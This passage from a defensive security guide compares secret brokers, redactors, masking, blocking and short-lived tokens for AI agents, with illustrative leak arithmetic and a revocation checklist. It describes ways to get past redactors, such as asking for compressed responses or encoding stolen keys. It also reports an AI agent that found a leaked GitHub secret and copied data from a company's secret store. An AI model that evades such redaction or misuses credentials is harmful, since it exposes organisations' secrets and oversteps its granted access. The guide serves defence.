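| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |

The first score seems to fall too far, because a vault doesn't stop anybody from pasting a key.

### What a broker leaves open

An approved service may repeat the key, for example in an error message that quotes the request. The broker knows the exact value and can search the response before the agent receives it. The three brokers below differ in how thoroughly they do this:

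| Broker | Forms it recognises | When it can't search a response |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Original, JSON-escaped, URL-encoded, Base64 | Returns an error |
| Permit | Original, Base64, lowercase hexadecimal, sometimes URL-encoded | Withholds the response |
| varlock | Original only | Passes the response on |

Redaction works well when a service repeats a secret by accident, but an attacker can often avoid it. varlock's *Credential proxy* explains that the agent's program can request compressed responses, which varlock's broker doesn't search. varlock advises users to assume that an agent can recover a secret from any approved service that repeats it. The only full remedy is not to approve such services.

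Some services issue new secrets. For example, BeyondTrust's *Create a new agent token* documents a request that returns a new token and shows it only once. No redactor has that value on its list, so masking depends on a format rule or a field name that suggests a secret. In one common case, managed sign-in exchanges, Docker replaces the tokens with placeholders unless a developer turns this off. It's safer to block the request. fnox can limit a key to certain paths and types of request, so an agent could comment on a code change but not create a token.

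Users also paste secrets into prompts. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions with an AI agent for security work. In 1,059 of them (0.46%), the user had pasted at least one credential into the prompt. The scan looked for known kinds of credential, so it probably missed many ordinary passwords. A broker can't protect a secret that it never handled, but if a rule recognises the secret, the software can mask it before the model request and then suggest storing it in the broker.

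Old files are another source of secrets. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of one company's agents that found keys in terminal start-up files, in settings files that any user could read, and in project files. McDaniel (2026) points out in *AI Insider Threat* that such keys let an agent act under identities that nobody meant to give it. Redaction may hide an old key when the agent reads the file, but a script can use the key without displaying it. The better fix is to delete the file and cancel the key.

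Redaction does not fix excessive permissions. An agent can delete a database through a broker without seeing the password. The SANS Institute notes that an agent's needs change with every task, which tempts companies to grant it every permission it might need. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that instead issues a new token each time one agent hands a subtask to another. Each token covers only that subtask, works only for the agent that receives it, and expires quickly.

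### Where redaction earns its place

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside GitHub Actions, are a good example of redaction as a second layer. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in its own container with no access to secrets. A proxy holds the key for the model provider, and a separate gateway holds the keys for tools. An agent without secrets can still misuse its tools, so GitHub also keeps detailed logs at each of these points.

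Those logs are new places where a key could appear. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a redactor therefore searches a run's files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets before the files are uploaded. Unlike many redactors, it runs even when an earlier step has failed.

Redaction works well as a second layer because the leaks are accidental and the system already knows the secret values. A broker holds every key it adds to requests, so it can supply the list of values to redact, and teams don't have to remember to register the keys.

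Masking also limits who can take a key from stored traces. Suppose 200 engineers can open a company's trace store, but only five need the hosting key. If the redactor masks the key, the other 195 can still debug the agent's runs but can't copy the key from the traces. The company should still restrict access to the traces, because the redactor will miss some secrets.

A match can also raise an alarm. If the broker works, the hosting key should never appear in the agent's files. If the redactor finds it there, something has gone wrong with the first layer. The redactor should therefore report the match as well as mask the key, so that someone can find the cause.

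The alert should identify the key without containing it. *What the Model Never Sees* (Asan, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Edge Delta does this. Each marker includes the secret's type and the first eight characters of its hash, so an engineer can see when the same key has appeared in two services. Edge Delta also records which agent and model were involved.

Asan says that nobody can reverse eight characters of a hash. That is true for a long random key but not for a weak password. Eight hexadecimal characters have about 4.3 billion possible values. If an attacker hashes a list of one million common passwords, the chance that any wrong one matches is about 0.02%, so a match almost certainly reveals the password. Computing the hash with a separate secret key that the attacker lacks would prevent this.

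### Masking, blocking and fixed fields

A redactor that finds a secret can mask the value or block the whole text. Masking lets the agent continue, but a text that contains one secret often contains others. In the deployment example, a format rule might recognise the hosting key in the configuration file and miss the database password two lines below. If the redactor masked only the key, the model would still receive the password. Blocking the file would withhold both.

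A false alarm does more damage when it blocks an output than when it redacts part of it. Since most alarms from a general detector may be false, it makes sense to block only on strong evidence, such as an exact match with a registered key. Blocking also works best where a delay does little harm. For example, GitHub holds all of an agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, and a separate AI agent then checks them. If the second agent flags a possible leaked secret or malicious code, GitHub publishes none of the changes.

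The third option is to allow only a fixed set of output fields. In *Redaction fails open*, the AI agent Hex describes this method in HeadlessTracker, a program it maintains to give AI agents access to cryptocurrency balances. HeadlessTracker uses an API key to request a balance, then copies only selected values, such as the currency, quantity and price, into a new record. If the service adds an unexpected field containing a credential, HeadlessTracker doesn't copy it.

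| Method | An unrecognised secret | A false alarm | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Gets out | Removes one value | Logs and error messages |
| Blocking | Gets out, unless something else in the text triggers the block | Withholds everything | Publishing text or sending it outside the company |
| Fixed fields | Stays in, unless it is inside a permitted field | Can't happen, because nothing searches for secrets | Tool results with a predictable structure |

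Fixed fields can still leak secrets, because a free-text field can hold a key and malicious code could encode one in the quantities. Error messages have no predictable structure, so Hex uses a redactor for them.

Edge Delta sends the original text if its redactor fails. Asan argues that a fault in data protection shouldn't stop the agent during an emergency. That choice is easier to defend when a broker has already kept most secrets away from the agent. But Edge Delta's agents read customers' logs, which may contain any secret that another program has printed. No broker keeps those secrets from the agents, so redaction is the main protection and a failure exposes them.

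### How many exposures get through

Suppose a company's agents accidentally expose 1,000 secrets in a year. The redactor has the exact values of 800 of them and catches 90% of those, missing the rest because they were encoded or split. It doesn't have the values of the other 200 but detects half of them. These rates are only illustrative.

| | Exposures | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known values | 800 | 720 | 80 |
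| Unknown values | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |

Unknown values make up a fifth of the exposures but more than half of the misses. Registering 100 of them would cut the total missed to 140. Raising the catch rate for known values from 90% to 95% would have the same effect.

The company might add a second redactor with the same catch rates. The first misses 18%, so it is tempting to multiply 18% by 18% and expect about 32 misses. The real number could be much higher:

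| Assumption about the second redactor | Secrets missed by both |
|---|---|
| Multiply the overall miss rates | 32 |
| Its misses are independent within each group | 58 |
| It uses the same rules | 180 |

Suppose two redactors each miss 10% of 800 known values and 50% of 200 unknown ones. If their misses are independent within each group, both redactors miss 8 known values (800 × 10% × 10%) and 50 unknown ones (200 × 50% × 50%), for a total of 58. Multiplying their overall miss rates (18% each) gives about 32, which is too low because unknown values are hard for both redactors. If the second redactor uses the same rules as the first, it catches nothing the first missed.

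Shared rules are common. The trace recorder in *NovaFabric* (2026), like Grafana's sanitizer, takes its rules from Gitleaks. It masks secrets, scans the masked text again and saves the result as a "redaction proof". Its rules don't cover passwords, JWTs or common private-key files, so the second scan will miss those too if it uses the same rules.

Redactors with different rules can complement each other. In Apiiro's sample of Claude Code settings files, Gitleaks and TruffleHog missed the same 215, fewer than the about 238 expected if their misses had been unrelated.

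A broker and a redactor fail for different reasons, so they work better together than two redactors would. But both can fail to protect a token that a service issues during a run, because the token is new to both.

None of these rates apply to an attacker, who can put every stolen key into a form the redactor misses. Gitleaks publishes its rules, and Docker lists the encodings it recognises, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which forms will work. Adding more redactors helps only if one of them recognises the form the attacker has chosen.

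### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

Shortening a secret's lifetime limits the harm if the redactor misses it. Suppose a company keeps traces for 30 days, a trace records a secret at a random point in the secret's lifetime, and nobody notices the leak or revokes the secret.

| | 90-day key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time it works while in the trace | 30 days | 15 minutes |
| Average time | 25 days | 7.5 minutes |
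| Average share of the trace's life | 83% | 0.02% |

In two thirds of cases, the key has more than 30 days left, so it works for as long as the trace exists. In the remaining third, it has between 0 and 30 days left, averaging 15. The overall average is therefore ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 15 = 25 days.

A key left in a trace will probably still work a week later, but a 15-minute token will have expired. The thieves in the Dragos study tested some stolen keys within hours, which would have been too late to use most 15-minute tokens.

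Short lifetimes also protect the tokens that services issue during a run, which are the secrets redactors handle worst. A team with limited resources should register its long-lived keys first and shorten the lifetimes of its other secrets.

According to *Credentials & Connections*, Permit's broker can use temporary AWS credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. fnox can issue a temporary credential when a request first needs it and revoke it when the agent's program exits. If something kills fnox first, the credential may stay valid until it expires, but fnox keeps a record so the user can revoke the credential later.

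Fifteen minutes is still long enough for a fast attacker. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. An AI agent searched GitHub for leaked secrets, found one and used it to sign in to a company's cloud account. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent began copying data from the company's secret store.

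A thief could also use those 15 minutes to create a new key that lasts for months. A short-lived token therefore needs narrow permissions that exclude issuing other credentials.

### What redaction costs

Redaction can break an agent's work. In Edge Delta's system, a marker replaces any credential in the earlier tool calls that the model reads. If the model copies one of those calls, it sends the marker instead of the credential, and the new call fails. Asan accepts this because an agent should get a secret from a connector each time it needs one. A broker's placeholder doesn't cause this problem, since the proxy replaces it with the real credential in every request.

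False alarms can be harder to notice. Many services return long lists one page at a time, with a field called `next_token` that marks where the next page starts. Masking this field would stop the agent after the first page, and the agent might report an incomplete list as complete. Edge Delta therefore exempts such fields. Docker warns that even when the match is correct, masking a secret may leave a response in a format that the receiving program can't read.

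Redaction also removes information that engineers need when they investigate a failure. If a log contains only "REDACTED", they can't tell whether a service used the wrong key or an expired one. Edge Delta uses hashes to help with this, and it masks only the secret part of a database address, so the username and server stay visible. It doesn't mask names, email addresses or IP addresses, because engineers need them to find out who changed what.

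The least visible drawback of redaction is false confidence. Edge Delta's dashboard, like those of many such products, shows how many secrets the product has kept from the model. In the calculation above, it would show 820 but not the 180 misses. If the redactor got worse, the number would fall, and a manager might think the agents had become more careful.

Tests of a redactor can mislead in the same way. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) does not score a redactor with its own detector, because the measured leak would be close to zero no matter what the redactor missed. A team can avoid this problem by planting canaries, including some in formats that no rule covers, and searching the output for their exact values.

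### Choosing the protection for each secret

| Secret | Threat | First layer | What redaction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key for a web service | Accidental printing | Broker | A lot, because the exact value is known and any match signals a fault |
| API key for a web service | Malicious tool or hidden instructions | Broker, sandbox and a short list of destinations | Little |
| Database password | Accidental printing | Wrapper and a database account with few permissions | A lot, unless the password is a common word |
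| Token issued during a run | Accidental printing | Short life, and a broker that handles the login | Some, if the token has a known format |
| Private key | Copying | A program outside the sandbox that signs on request | Some, if the rule covers the whole key |
| Secret pasted by a user | Exposure to the model provider | A way to store the secret in the broker instead | Some, but only before the model request |
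| Old key in a forgotten file | The agent finds and uses it | Deleting and cancelling the key, and a sandbox that hides the file | A little when the agent reads the file, nothing when a script uses the key |
| Any secret with excessive permissions | The agent misuses its access | Narrower permissions and human approval | Nothing |

Docker's software already supports the first layer listed for private keys. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures, but they can't read the key.

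Where redaction adds little, a company shouldn't count it as protection when deciding what access to give an agent. It may still be worth running, because even attackers sometimes print a key unchanged.

### What to do when the redactor fires

Before responding to a match, the company needs to establish whether it is a real secret. An exact match with a long registered key leaves no doubt, so software can begin the response automatically. A match based only on random-looking characters needs a human check, or the company will waste time responding to harmless strings such as commit hashes.

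It also matters where the match happened. If a broker masks a key that an approved service has just sent back, the key has reached nobody new. If a redactor finds a key in a trace, the model provider has probably received it already. In that case, four steps should follow:

1. **Treat earlier copies as exposed.** The redactor has cleaned one copy. Every component that handled the text before it may hold another, including the local transcript and the model provider's logs.
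2. **Revoke the secret.** Deleting the trace isn't enough, because somebody may have copied it. The team should confirm that the service now rejects the old key and cancel any tokens that came from it. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does the latter automatically, by cancelling every token further down the chain. Open connections may also need closing. In Permit's default mode for encrypted traffic, a connection that is already open continues after revocation.
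3. **Replace it.** The new key should go into the broker and onto the redactor's list, with no more permissions than the task needs. If the service accepts two keys at once, the team can switch to the new one before revoking the old one and avoid an outage. This is reasonable for a key in an internal trace, but a key on a public website needs revoking immediately. The old value should stay on the list so that the redactor keeps masking it, which shows where copies remain.
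4. **Search other paths.** The team should look for the old key in places the redactor doesn't cover, such as settings files, error reports and backups. Searching after revocation is safer, because the search itself puts the key into new logs. Hartman also recommends comparing the service's own records with the broker's. If the service logged a request that the broker never sent, somebody else has used the key.
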